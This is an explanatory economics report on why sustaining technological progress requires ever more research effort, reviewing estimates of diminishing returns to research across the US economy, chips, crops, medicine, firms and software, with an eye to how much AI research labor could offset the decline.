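# How much AI research labor would offset declining idea productivity across science

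## Why does steady progress need ever more research effort?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Economists attribute much of that growth to technological progress, which they attribute to research. People search for new ideas, and some of those ideas let the same workers and machines produce more. Since the 1990s, economists have tried to measure how much research a given rate of progress takes, and have found that the amount keeps rising. By the 2000s, the United States was putting more than twenty times as much effort into research as in the 1930s, but its technology was advancing no faster.

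The usual measure of technology for a whole economy is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain. If a country keeps the same workforce and the same machines and still produces 1 percent more than the year before, its TFP has grown by 1 percent. On the input side economists count effective researchers, which means research effort in units of a standard researcher. Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by the number of effective researchers working on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, begin from the identity that follows:

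growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective researchers

If a million researchers raise TFP by 1 percent a year, and a generation later it takes two million to do the same, research productivity has halved.

Progress here means percentage growth, which some critics dispute as the right measure. An essay in an OECD volume illustrates the dispute with crop yields. A constant research effort may add the same absolute amount to yields every year while the percentage gain falls from 1.5 to 1.0 percent, because the base has grown. Some readers would deny that ideas have become harder to find in such a case. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They still use percentage growth because growth theory, and the 2 percent record it is meant to explain, are about percentages.

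### The idea production function

The identity holds whatever happens, so it cannot predict anything. For that, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on how AI might speed up research, write it this way:

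growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which for a whole economy means TFP. S is the number of effective researchers. The constant α is the general efficiency of research.

The exponent λ, called the duplication parameter, determines how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Below 1, they make less, for instance because two teams spend a year on the same discovery. With λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.7. Economists have not agreed on a value. Bloom and colleagues use 1 for their main results and 0.75 as a check, and they mention one earlier author who considered values above 1, reasoning that researchers also help one another.

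The exponent β, the difficulty parameter, sets how quickly research productivity falls as technology advances. One estimate for the US economy is β = 2.4, paired with λ = 0.75. Once technology had doubled, a fixed group of researchers would make progress at less than a fifth of its former rate. Restoring the old rate would take about nine times as many researchers (2 to the power 2.4/0.75).

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) shows that if β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help researchers make further absolute gains, but not by enough to maintain the percentage growth rate. If β is above 1, even absolute gains get harder. Jones estimates that β is roughly 3 for the US economy, assuming λ = 1. The objection from constant absolute gains may therefore apply to particular crops, but it does not apply to the economy as a whole.

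### Romer's case and Jones's case

In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, technology improved for reasons outside the model. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, trace how later economists explained technological progress within their models, with Paul Romer's 1990 model treating new ideas as the output of deliberate research. Romer's central observation was that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use copies of a spreadsheet program that was written once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the number of ideas per person.

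Romer's model also amounts to setting β = 0. The term A^(−β) then equals 1, so growth depends on S alone. A constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth indefinitely, and a larger number can sustain faster growth. A permanent government subsidy for research would permanently raise the growth rate. Economists call this link between the size of the research sector and the growth rate a scale effect.

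Jones (1995) argued that the history of the industrialized countries contradicts Romer's model, because research there had expanded enormously and growth had not sped up. He proposed a modified version in which research still produces the technology, but long-run growth depends on quantities that economists usually take as given, such as the population growth rate. In the notation above, this means β is greater than 0. Models of this kind, in which steady progress requires research effort to keep growing, are called semi-endogenous growth models.

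The two cases differ in how long extra researchers speed up growth. *Growth* (Jones, 1998), a review of the field, sorts models by whether the size of the population affects the long-run growth rate or only the long-run level of income. In Romer's case (with λ = 1), 10 percent more researchers make growth a tenth faster for as long as they keep working. In Jones's case, they speed up growth temporarily, after which the economy returns to its old growth rate with a permanently higher level of income.

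Several economists defended β = 0 by applying it to each product separately. A growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the total number of researchers may rise without any increase in the number working on each product. Research productivity could then be constant for each product while appearing to fall in totals for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues examined data on chips, crops, diseases and individual firms largely to test this possibility, and found research productivity falling in nearly every case.

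### The steady path

How fast must research effort grow to keep progress steady? The answer takes a few lines. If technology grows at a constant rate, the left side of the idea production function is constant, so the right side must be constant too. Since α does not change, S^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. A quantity raised to a power grows at that power times its own growth rate, which gives

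λ × growth of S = β × growth of A

and therefore

growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, λ is 0.75, β is 2.4 and research effort grows at 4 percent a year, so technology grows at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. If λ is 1 instead, the matching estimate of β is 3.1 and technology grows at 1.29 percent a year. The estimate of β is lower when λ is lower because crowding among researchers then explains more of the historical fall in research productivity, and β explains less. λ and β affect steady growth only through their ratio, but the effect of a sudden jump in the number of researchers also depends on λ itself.

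The formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers, but not the number itself or α. Bloom and colleagues compare this situation to that of Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. A country that doubles its researchers once, and then lets the number grow at the old rate, gets a burst of progress that fades. How long the burst lasts depends on β. Jones works through an economy whose technology is growing at 2 percent a year when its steady rate is 1 percent. With β = 3, growth falls halfway to the steady rate in about 14 years. With β = 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, the same fall takes about 200 years, so a temporary gain there could last longer than a human lifetime.

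The formula also applies only if an economy settles onto a steady path. Le Van and colleagues add obsolescence to such a model and show that the economy might not settle. If existing knowledge makes new ideas hard enough to find, an economy can build up more knowledge than it can sustain, discover too little to replace what goes out of date, and then speed up again once the stock has shrunk. But they present the parameter values behind their simulated cycles as a stress test of the theory and do not claim that any real economy has them.

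### The US record since the 1930s

For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as average TFP growth in each decade divided by the number of effective researchers. Between the 1930s and the early 2010s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. If TFP growth had stayed level, the rise in effort would have meant a 23-fold fall in productivity. The remaining factor, a little under 2, reflects slower TFP growth.

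Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, despite a slight recovery in the 1990s, when TFP growth picked up. Over the whole period it halved about every 13 years, so the country would have had to double its research effort every 13 years to hold growth constant. Actual effort grew 4.3 percent a year, which doubled it only about every 16 years.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort using investment in "intellectual property products" from the US national accounts. Most of this is research and development (R&D) spending, but it also includes software, books, music and films. They divide the total by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to estimate how many such workers could have been hired with that money.

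Dividing research spending by a wage has several advantages over counting researchers. The total includes spending on laboratories and materials, and less able researchers, who presumably earn less, count for less. It also avoids biasing the test against Romer. In a growing economy, research spending rises with incomes even if the number of researchers stays the same, so correcting only for inflation would make research productivity appear to fall even if β were 0.

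The series has weak points. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less exceptional. Graduate pay would then understate the rising price of a researcher of fixed ability, making the growth in effort look too large. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used output per person instead of graduate earnings. They leave out research done abroad, from which the United States also benefits, and part of TFP growth comes from better use of existing resources rather than new ideas. These problems could shift the estimate of β a good deal, but to reduce it to 0 they would have to account for a 23-fold rise in effort that produced no acceleration. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, keeps the same conclusion.

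### Where more researchers could come from

US research effort grew so quickly because the population grew and a larger share of it went into research. Jones (2002) found that the share of American workers in R&D tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over three-quarters of 1 percent. In his 2021 survey, he attributes 0.7 of the 1.3 percentage points of annual TFP growth since the 1950s to the rising share of people in research, 0.3 to population growth, and 0.3 to better allocation of resources, such as the opening of skilled professions to women and Black Americans. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between the first two depends on how strong he assumes the returns to research are.

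The share of people doing research cannot rise forever, and once it levels off, research effort grows only as fast as the population. If the population grows 1 percent a year, the steady-path formula gives technology growth of about 0.3 percent a year. In the lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*, Jones (2023) reaches the same figure for long-run growth in income per person, which has historically been 2 percent. Jones concludes that growth must slow unless something changes.

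Growth in research effort may already be slowing. According to Jones's 2021 survey, the number of researchers employed in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If US researchers were the only source of new ideas and each US growth rate were permanent, the formula (with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4) would give technology growth of about 1.1 percent a year at the earlier rate and 0.7 percent at the later one. Adding China and Russia to the OECD total removes most of the slowdown, but Jones is unsure how much of China's research has advanced the frontier and how much has gone into catching up.

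Population growth is slowing. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the world rate at about 1 percent and declining. In high-income countries, women have 1.7 children on average, too few to keep the population constant without immigration. Jones shows that if the number of researchers shrinks, the level of technology approaches a ceiling. If technology starts out growing at 1.25 percent a year and research effort falls by 1 percent a year, the level of technology would never double, assuming the same λ and β.

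Jones thinks many people who could do research do not. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, and as late as 2016 women made up less than 12 percent of US inventors. He estimates that tripling the number of researchers would eventually raise incomes by about 44 percent. This gain is large, but it would take decades to arrive and would happen only once. Better schooling has the same limit, because a researcher with twenty years of education is more capable than one with ten by some fixed amount, and years of education can't keep increasing.

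Jones also raises the possibility that AI could assist or replace human researchers. Birth rates do not limit the number of AI systems, so AI research could in principle keep growing after the human workforce stops growing. Past automation gives some reason for caution, since Jones points out that growth slowed even as computers, laboratory equipment and the web took over parts of research. On the figures above, holding technology growth at 1.25 percent a year requires research effort to grow by 4 percent a year, and faster progress requires effort to grow faster. Could AI supply that growth, and for how long?

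## How fast do returns to research diminish in different fields?

The figure of 4 percent a year depends on a single β for the whole US economy, and individual fields' values differ widely from it. Bloom and colleagues also estimated β for computer chips, four crops and publicly traded firms, with results from slightly below 0 to above 7. They measured the fall in research productivity for medicine but could not derive a β from it.

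The table lists their results. The half-life is how many years research productivity takes to halve at its average rate of decline. Every β is calculated assuming λ = 1.

| Field and measure | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Half-life (years) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.1 (2020 article); 3.4 (2017 working paper) |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
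| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | none (doubles in 55) | −0.9 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 |
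| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – |
| Cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 | – |
| Cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.7% | 12 | – |
| Breast cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | −6.1% | 11 | – |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 | – |
| Heart disease, per publication | 1968–2011 | −3.7% | 19 | – |
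| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | – |
| Firms, by sales | 3 decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |
| Firms, by stock market value | 3 decades | −9.2% | 8 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by employment | 3 decades | −14.5% | 5 | 1.8 |
| Firms, by sales per worker | 3 decades | −4.5% | 15 | 1.1 |

All of these numbers except the β of 3.1 come from the 2017 working paper. The chip figures also match those in *A dearth of ideas* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article. The working paper has some small inconsistencies. Its summary table, which the rows above follow, gives a decline of 5.3 percent a year for the whole economy, while the main text gives 5.1 percent. The detailed results for medicine give 5.1 percent for cancer trials and 6.8 percent for breast cancer publications, which fit the total declines better than the table's figures do.

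### Chips, and why β differs from the rate of decline

Research on computer chips has lost productivity faster than research in the economy as a whole, yet its β is by far the lowest of the positive values. The reason is that the yearly decline depends on how fast the technology advanced as well as on β. With λ = 1, the idea production function makes research productivity equal to α × A^(−β). Each 1 percent rise in A then lowers research productivity by about β percent, which gives

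yearly fall in research productivity = β × yearly growth of A

For chips, Bloom and colleagues define A as the number of transistors on a chip. Under Moore's law that number doubles about every two years, or grows by 35 percent a year. Dividing the 6.8 percent decline in research productivity by 35 percent gives a β of 0.2. For the whole economy, TFP grew by only about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent, so β is above 3. For wheat, research productivity fell half as fast as in chips by the broader of its two measures, but yields grew by less than 1 percent a year, so β is 3.7.

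Each doubling of chip density lowers research productivity by 13 percent (β = 0.2), while each doubling of TFP lowers it by 88 percent (β = 3.1). Research productivity for chips still fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 because density doubled more than twenty times, whereas TFP growing at 1.5 percent a year takes 46 years to double once.

Chip density kept growing at a steady rate because firms increased the effective number of researchers 18-fold over the period, exactly offsetting the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms did this because many other industries use chips, and demand for better ones grew fast enough to justify the cost. If firms had kept the number of researchers constant, chips would have improved more slowly, and research productivity would have fallen more slowly too. A steep yearly decline in research productivity can therefore reflect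 heavy investment in a field where progress is comparatively easy.

As with crops, new drugs and firms, the research input for chips is R&D spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. The spending covers 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment around the world. Some of these firms also do unrelated research. For example, semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried several ways of using the firms' patents to estimate how much each spent on semiconductor research. Depending on the method, the industry's research productivity fell by a factor of 8 to 26.

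Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall in research productivity. This reflects Intel's growth more than a trend across the chip industry, since the company did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971 and had much room to grow. Even so, the fall of 13.6 percent a year implies a β of only about 0.4. The low β for chips therefore depends little on which firms are counted, but it does depend on measuring progress by transistor density. Some engineers prefer other measures, such as energy efficiency, according to Clancy's essay for the OECD.

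### Crops

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, output is the growth in average US yield per acre, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. In Iowa, corn yields more than doubled between 1963 and 2020 because farmers planted more than twice as densely, while each plant bore about as much grain as before, according to the economist Matt Clancy in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

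Bloom and colleagues measure combined public and private research spending on each crop in two ways. The narrow measure includes only work on the seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad measure adds crop protection, mainly herbicides and pesticides. For corn, the narrow measure grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while the broad one grew only 5.3-fold. Both are compared with the same yields, so the difference between a β of 7.2 and one of 4.5 comes entirely from the choice of research measure. The broad measure seems the better match, because research against weeds and insects also helps to raise yields. It puts β for corn, soybeans and wheat between 3.7 and 4.5, somewhat above the value for the whole economy.

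Cotton is the exception. By the broad measure, research effort rose 1.7-fold and research productivity rose by about the same factor, so yields were growing nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. The formula then gives a β of −0.9, which would mean that each advance made the next one easier. The narrow measure gives a β of 2.5 over the same forty years, because seed research on cotton grew more than tenfold. The negative value is weak evidence that cotton research escapes diminishing returns, because it appears under only one of the two measures.

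For corn, by contrast, research productivity fell by more than twice as much as research effort rose, so yields grew less than half as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Clancy also points to long stretches in which research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant and yields kept growing at a constant rate, a pattern that forty-year averages hide. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (2022), the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey dispute the wider conclusions that Bloom and colleagues draw about the productivity slowdown.

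### Medicine

One of Bloom and colleagues' two measures of medical research output is the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. The input is pharmaceutical companies' R&D spending. Approvals showed little trend from 1970, while research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered because 2014 and 2015 were two of the best years for approvals. The total decline by 2014 was fivefold. A simple count weights every drug equally, although only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes.

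The other kind of output is the number of years of life saved from a particular disease. Bloom and colleagues multiply three quantities:

years of life saved = share of deaths due to the disease × average years of life lost per death × percentage fall in the death rate

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the death rate for cancer from five-year survival after diagnosis. For heart disease it uses deaths among people aged 55 to 64, because much of the improvement came from fewer people getting the disease. Research spending is hard to divide among diseases, so the paper measures research input by counting medical publications about each disease or, more narrowly, only those that involve clinical trials.

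The two cancer rows in the table differ so much because cancer trials increased 14-fold between 1975 and 2006, while cancer publications overall increased 3.5-fold. The average decline of 0.6 percent a year per publication is also misleading, because research productivity for cancer rose substantially until the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 with just over one. For breast cancer, the figure fell from about 16 years to less than one. Bloom and colleagues take this rise and fall to mean that ideas may get easier to find in a young field before they get harder.

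There is no β for medical research here because the formula divides the decline in research productivity by the technology's percentage growth, and medical progress has no natural percentage growth rate. Life expectancy at birth in the United States has risen roughly linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for fitting the idea production function, points out that it can be unclear whether A should be a series itself, its logarithm or its exponential. The exponential of life expectancy would grow at a steady percentage rate, as the model requires, but that rate would depend on the unit. A would grow by 18 percent a year with life expectancy measured in years, and by 1.8 percent with it measured in decades. If research productivity were falling by 3.6 percent a year, β would be 0.2 in the first case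 and 2 in the second. The choice of unit would therefore determine whether medical research looked almost as favorable as chips or ten times less so.

The same problem affects new drugs. Thirty approvals a year amount to 3 percent growth if 1,000 drugs already exist and 1 percent if 3,000 do, so the estimate of β would depend on when the count began.

### Firms

Chips, crops and diseases might be unusual cases, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the analysis with publicly traded US companies. They began with 15,128 firms that reported R&D spending after 1980. They measured input as each firm's R&D spending and output as its average growth over a decade in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. They kept only decades in which a firm grew, reasoning that innovation does not cause a firm to shrink.

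Bloom and colleagues' main sample based on sales contains 469 firms that they could follow across three decades. Research productivity fell ninefold on average, though it rose at 12 percent of the firms. The models with β = 0 predict constant research productivity, but fewer than 5 percent of firms had roughly constant productivity. Excluding shrinking firms had little effect on the result. When Bloom and colleagues put them back in and set their growth at 1 percent, the sample doubled and the yearly decline changed only from 11.1 to 10.3 percent. Clancy mentions a similar exercise for Germany and China that also found declines.

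The β values here are close to 1, well below the value for the whole economy, because the firms in the sample were growing quickly. A decline of 11.1 percent and a β of 1.1 imply sales growth of about 10 percent a year. But a firm can increase its sales by entering a new market, as Clancy notes, or by taking customers from a rival. The β for sales therefore measures how hard it is to keep a successful company growing, and is not a suitable estimate for technology.

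A more recent study of US firms found no decline in research productivity when it counted patents as output. Its abstract appears in *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Over 45 years, the average number of patents per unit of R&D increased, and the link between a firm's patents and its labor productivity stayed fairly steady. If every patent raised productivity by the same percentage, which is a large assumption, β would be 0 or lower. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research.

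### Software

Software is the field closest to AI research, and the estimates for it are newer and less settled. Economists who study it usually report the ratio r = λ/β, which Erdil and colleagues call the returns to research effort. Under the steady-path formula, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so each doubling of effort goes with r doublings of the technology. The ratio is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the whole US economy.

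The technology here is usually software efficiency, meaning how little computing power a program needs to reach a given level of performance. Among other cases, Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have updated frequently. Between 2013 and 2024, newer versions reached the same playing strength with less and less computing power. Most of the gains were gradual, but efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added neural networks. Dividing one growth rate by another works best when both are steady, so Erdil and colleagues also used statistical models that allow for random variation and sudden jumps.

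*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses an estimate that r for software is about 1.25 across several fields, including chess and computer vision. That makes β/λ equal to 0.8. If λ is 1, as in the table, β for software is 0.8, higher than for chips and much lower than for the economy as a whole. *GATE* sets λ at 0.4, which makes β 0.32, and allows for roughly a tenfold range of uncertainty. Because the β of 0.2 for chips assumes a different λ, the two fields should be compared by β/λ, which is 0.8 for software and 0.2 for chips.

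The choice of what to count as research effort affects estimates of r at least as much for software as for corn. One could count only the people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. A narrow group usually starts small and grows quickly, which makes r look lower. An r above 1 has attracted attention because software that did its own research might then improve at an accelerating rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this work the most detailed study yet of returns to software research, but considers the evidence for such acceleration inconclusive.

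A 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, which Clancy describes, measured progress in machine learning by accuracy on standard tests and compared it with the number of people publishing papers. The number of researchers in computer vision grew about tenfold, but progress across 56 measures did not speed up. Results were similar for language processing and for learning on graphs. This does not contradict the estimate of 1.25, because research productivity falls whenever β is positive, even if r is above 1. Test accuracy also cannot exceed 100 percent, so it may show slow progress in years when efficiency is improving quickly.

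*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a way to estimate r for the companies that build the largest AI models, based on growth in algorithmic efficiency and in research effort. Research effort combines human researchers, the computing power they use for experiments, and the computing power for AI systems that help with research, each weighted by the money spent on it.

The data for this calculation vary widely. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency in the main stage of training triples every year. By another, which counts all stages of building and running a model, efficiency improves tenfold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. As an illustration, if total research effort also tripled each year, the lower efficiency estimate would give an r of 1 and the higher one an r of about 2.1. These correspond to β/λ values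 of 1 and about 0.5, on either side of the earlier 0.8.

Staff numbers alone would not be a good measure of effort, because computing power also grew quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that some gains credited to researchers may have come from more computing, which would make existing estimates of r too high. Those estimates also cover the efficiency of training models but not of running them, for which returns could be different. For now, a β/λ of about 0.5 to 1 is a reasonable estimate for software, but a value outside that range would not be surprising.

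### Other industries and the sciences

Clancy collects several results on whether research productivity fell, but they do not give a β. Miyagawa and Ishikawa divided TFP growth by effective researchers for industries in Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States from 1996 to 2015. Research productivity in manufacturing fell in all five countries. In Japan, it rose in some manufacturing industries and fell in others, and the overall fall was not statistically significant. Results for information services were also mixed, and in Germany TFP growth per researcher in that sector was higher in the second decade than in the first. Twenty years is a short time for measuring a trend in TFP, so these results are better evidence of variety among industries than of β in any one industry.

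For physics, chemistry and basic biology, none of the studies in Clancy's essay for the OECD provides a usable β. Researchers have only indirect signs of how fast these sciences are advancing, and most of the signs point to a slowdown:

- Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes in the sciences went to discoveries published in the preceding 20 years. The share is now closer to 50 percent.
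- The number of exceptional scientists in physics and the life sciences, as counted from reference books, rose relative to population until about 1950 and has fallen since.
- The share of citations that go to recent papers has declined since the 1960s.
- The variety of phrases in the titles of scientific papers, in samples of equal size, grew for most of the twentieth century but has shrunk since 2005.

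The number of papers per author is an exception. It was stable through the twentieth century and has since risen slightly, though papers may contribute less than they used to. Clancy's companion essay, *Science is getting harder*, concludes that discoveries are getting smaller on average.

None of these signs can replace A in the idea production function. A falling share of recent Nobel Prizes suggests that physics has slowed, but it can't be used to work out whether knowledge of physics grew by 1 percent or 5 percent last year, and calculating β requires such a rate. Bloom and colleagues speculate that β may be large for airplane speed and for education, where progress has been slow, but they have no estimate for either.

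In other cases, researchers can measure the output but lack data on the research input. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light, which economists have tracked over a long period. But electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all helped lower the price, and each came from a different line of research. Bloom and colleagues left light out because they did not know how to construct a series covering all the relevant R&D, as they explain in a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote.

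## How reliable are these estimates?

Every β in the table depends on an assumption about λ, because economists can usually measure only the ratio of the two. Rearranging the steady-path formula gives

β/λ = growth of research effort / growth of technology

Any pair of values for β and λ with the right ratio fits the data equally well. Between 1948 and 2014, according to Erdil and colleagues, US research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year and TFP by 1.41 percent, so β/λ was about 3.7. A λ of 1 and a β of 3.7 would produce this history, but so would a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.8. Research productivity fell entirely because ideas got harder to find in the first case, while half of the fall came from crowding among researchers in the second.

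The two values of β given earlier for the US economy, 3.1 with λ = 1 and 2.4 with λ = 0.75, amount to the same estimate, since β/λ is 3.1 in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

A sudden change in research effort could let us distinguish the effect of λ from that of β. If the number of researchers doubled overnight, technology would still be at its old level, so β would make no difference at first. The rate of progress would double if λ were 1, but rise by only 41 percent if λ were 0.5. US research effort has mostly grown smoothly, so the US data provide little evidence of this kind.

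### Four ways to fit the equation

Erdil and colleagues compare four methods of estimating the idea production function. The simplest is the ratio of growth rates above. It needs very little data, but it can mislead when research effort and technology are not both growing steadily. The idea production function implies that A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to S^λ, so A^β works like a running total of past research effort. If a country keeps the same number of researchers for ten years, the total keeps rising and technology advances. But research effort has not grown, so the ratio gives a β/λ of 0, as if ideas never got harder to find.

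Another method is linear regression. Taking logarithms turns the idea production function into

log(growth rate of A) = log α + λ log S − β log A + random error

and standard software can then estimate λ and β. The method fails if technology ever stands still or declines, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. US TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, which ruled out regression for the US data. Measuring growth over longer periods would hide the decline, but the method also requires periods short enough that research effort barely changes within them.

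Regression also has trouble when research effort and technology rise together. In the US data their correlation is 0.974, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ reduces the effective number of observations to

effective observations = actual observations × (1 − ρ²)

The 67 years of US data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The equation has three unknowns, and allowing for random error adds at least a fourth. More advanced methods cannot solve this problem, but it has little effect on estimates of the ratio between λ and β.

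For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues added random shocks to the equation and used maximum likelihood to find the parameter values that made the observed history most probable. The best fit was a β of 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and a λ of 1.3 (standard error 0.8). They then refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. Among the 94 refits that gave a positive λ, the median β/λ was about 4, and one standard error either way gives a range of about 3.3 to 5.1. Bloom and colleagues' figure of 3.1 is slightly below that range.

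Maximum likelihood works best with plenty of data and a realistic description of the shocks. The model can treat shocks as independent for each unit of research or as shared by all research done at the same time. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice substantially changes the estimates, and there is little theoretical basis for choosing between the two.

Where data are scarce, as in several areas of software, the estimates come from Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible parameter values and narrow it using the data. These methods work even with fewer observations than unknowns, but the results then stay close to the starting assumptions. A researcher who chooses those assumptions after looking at the data counts the same evidence twice.

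The US results have a more serious weakness. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, affects TFP at all. Six of the 100 resampled versions gave a negative λ, which would mean that hiring researchers slows progress, and a formal test could not rule out a λ of 0 (p = 0.13).

It is hard to believe that the United States could have closed all its laboratories without slowing its technology. More likely, the research series measures the wrong thing, or one country's history is too short to show the effect. Erdil and colleagues accept that if λ is well above 0, β is too, but readers need reasons from outside this dataset to believe that λ is well above 0.

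### Errors in the measurements

Even the best statistical method can't correct a mismeasured growth rate. For example, doubling research budgets may not double research, because firms competing for the same scientists bid up their pay. Dividing spending by wages corrects for some of this, but not if the next researcher hired is less productive than the average one.

TFP is harder to measure than research spending, because economists calculate it as the growth left after accounting for labor and capital. One estimate puts China's TFP growth at 3.6 percent a year from 1978 to 2004, while another puts it at roughly zero. Erdil and colleagues trace the gap to a dispute over the size of China's economy in 1978. With the same growth in research effort, the first figure would give an ordinary value of β/λ and the second an enormous one.

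US data are less controversial, but economists still have to decide how much TFP growth to credit to research. Jones attributes 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of TFP growth to better allocation of resources. Leaving out that portion raises β/λ from 3.1 to about 4.0.

Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews by Neves and Sequeira of published estimates that give some guidance on λ. One found that returns diminish only weakly as the stock of ideas grows, and the other that they diminish fairly strongly as research inputs grow. Together, the reviews suggest that λ is below 1 and that crowding explains more of the fall in research productivity than Bloom and colleagues' main estimates allow.

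### Are newer researchers less able?

A country that greatly expands its research workforce may have to hire people who are less good at research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate how much this contributed to the fall in US research productivity. They define researchers as college graduates in scientific, engineering and related jobs whose main activity is research or development. The number of researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labor force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

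Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. In their model, people decide whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers, depending partly on what they could earn. If an expanding profession takes in less able people, its earnings should become more spread out, as researchers' earnings did. They also followed individual graduates between 2010 and 2015 and found that those who left research had been earning about 8 percent less than those who stayed. This suggests that people who narrowly choose research over another career are less able than the average researcher.

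By this estimate, the average ability of US researchers fell by 49 percent. Nearly all of the decline came from the expansion of college education, as graduates went from about 10 to 37 percent of workers. Adjusted for ability, the sixfold rise in researchers is only a threefold rise in research effort. This adjustment makes the model's predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high. Assuming λ = 1, that corresponds to lowering β from 1.8 to about 1.0.

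In an updated version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the decline at 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021. They also present evidence that does not depend on pay. In two long-running surveys of young Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997, scientists and engineers in the later group scored lower on a military aptitude test, while other workers' scores did not shift in the same way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s were cited about 40 percent less than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that inexperience could explain part of this citation gap, because newcomers have more existing knowledge to learn.

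The estimated decline in ability depends on the strong assumption that all of the widening in graduates' earnings came from changes in who went to college and into research. If technology or trade raised the pay of the best graduates for other reasons, ability fell by less than estimated. Reassuringly, the 2024 model implies that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 32 percent higher if their average ability had not fallen, which is close to the roughly 30 percent in an earlier study by Carneiro and Lee.

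The table shows how much the estimates for the US economy differ.

| Estimate | λ | β | β/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 (assumed) | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 0.75 (assumed) | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Erdil and colleagues, ratio of growth rates | – | – | 3.7 |
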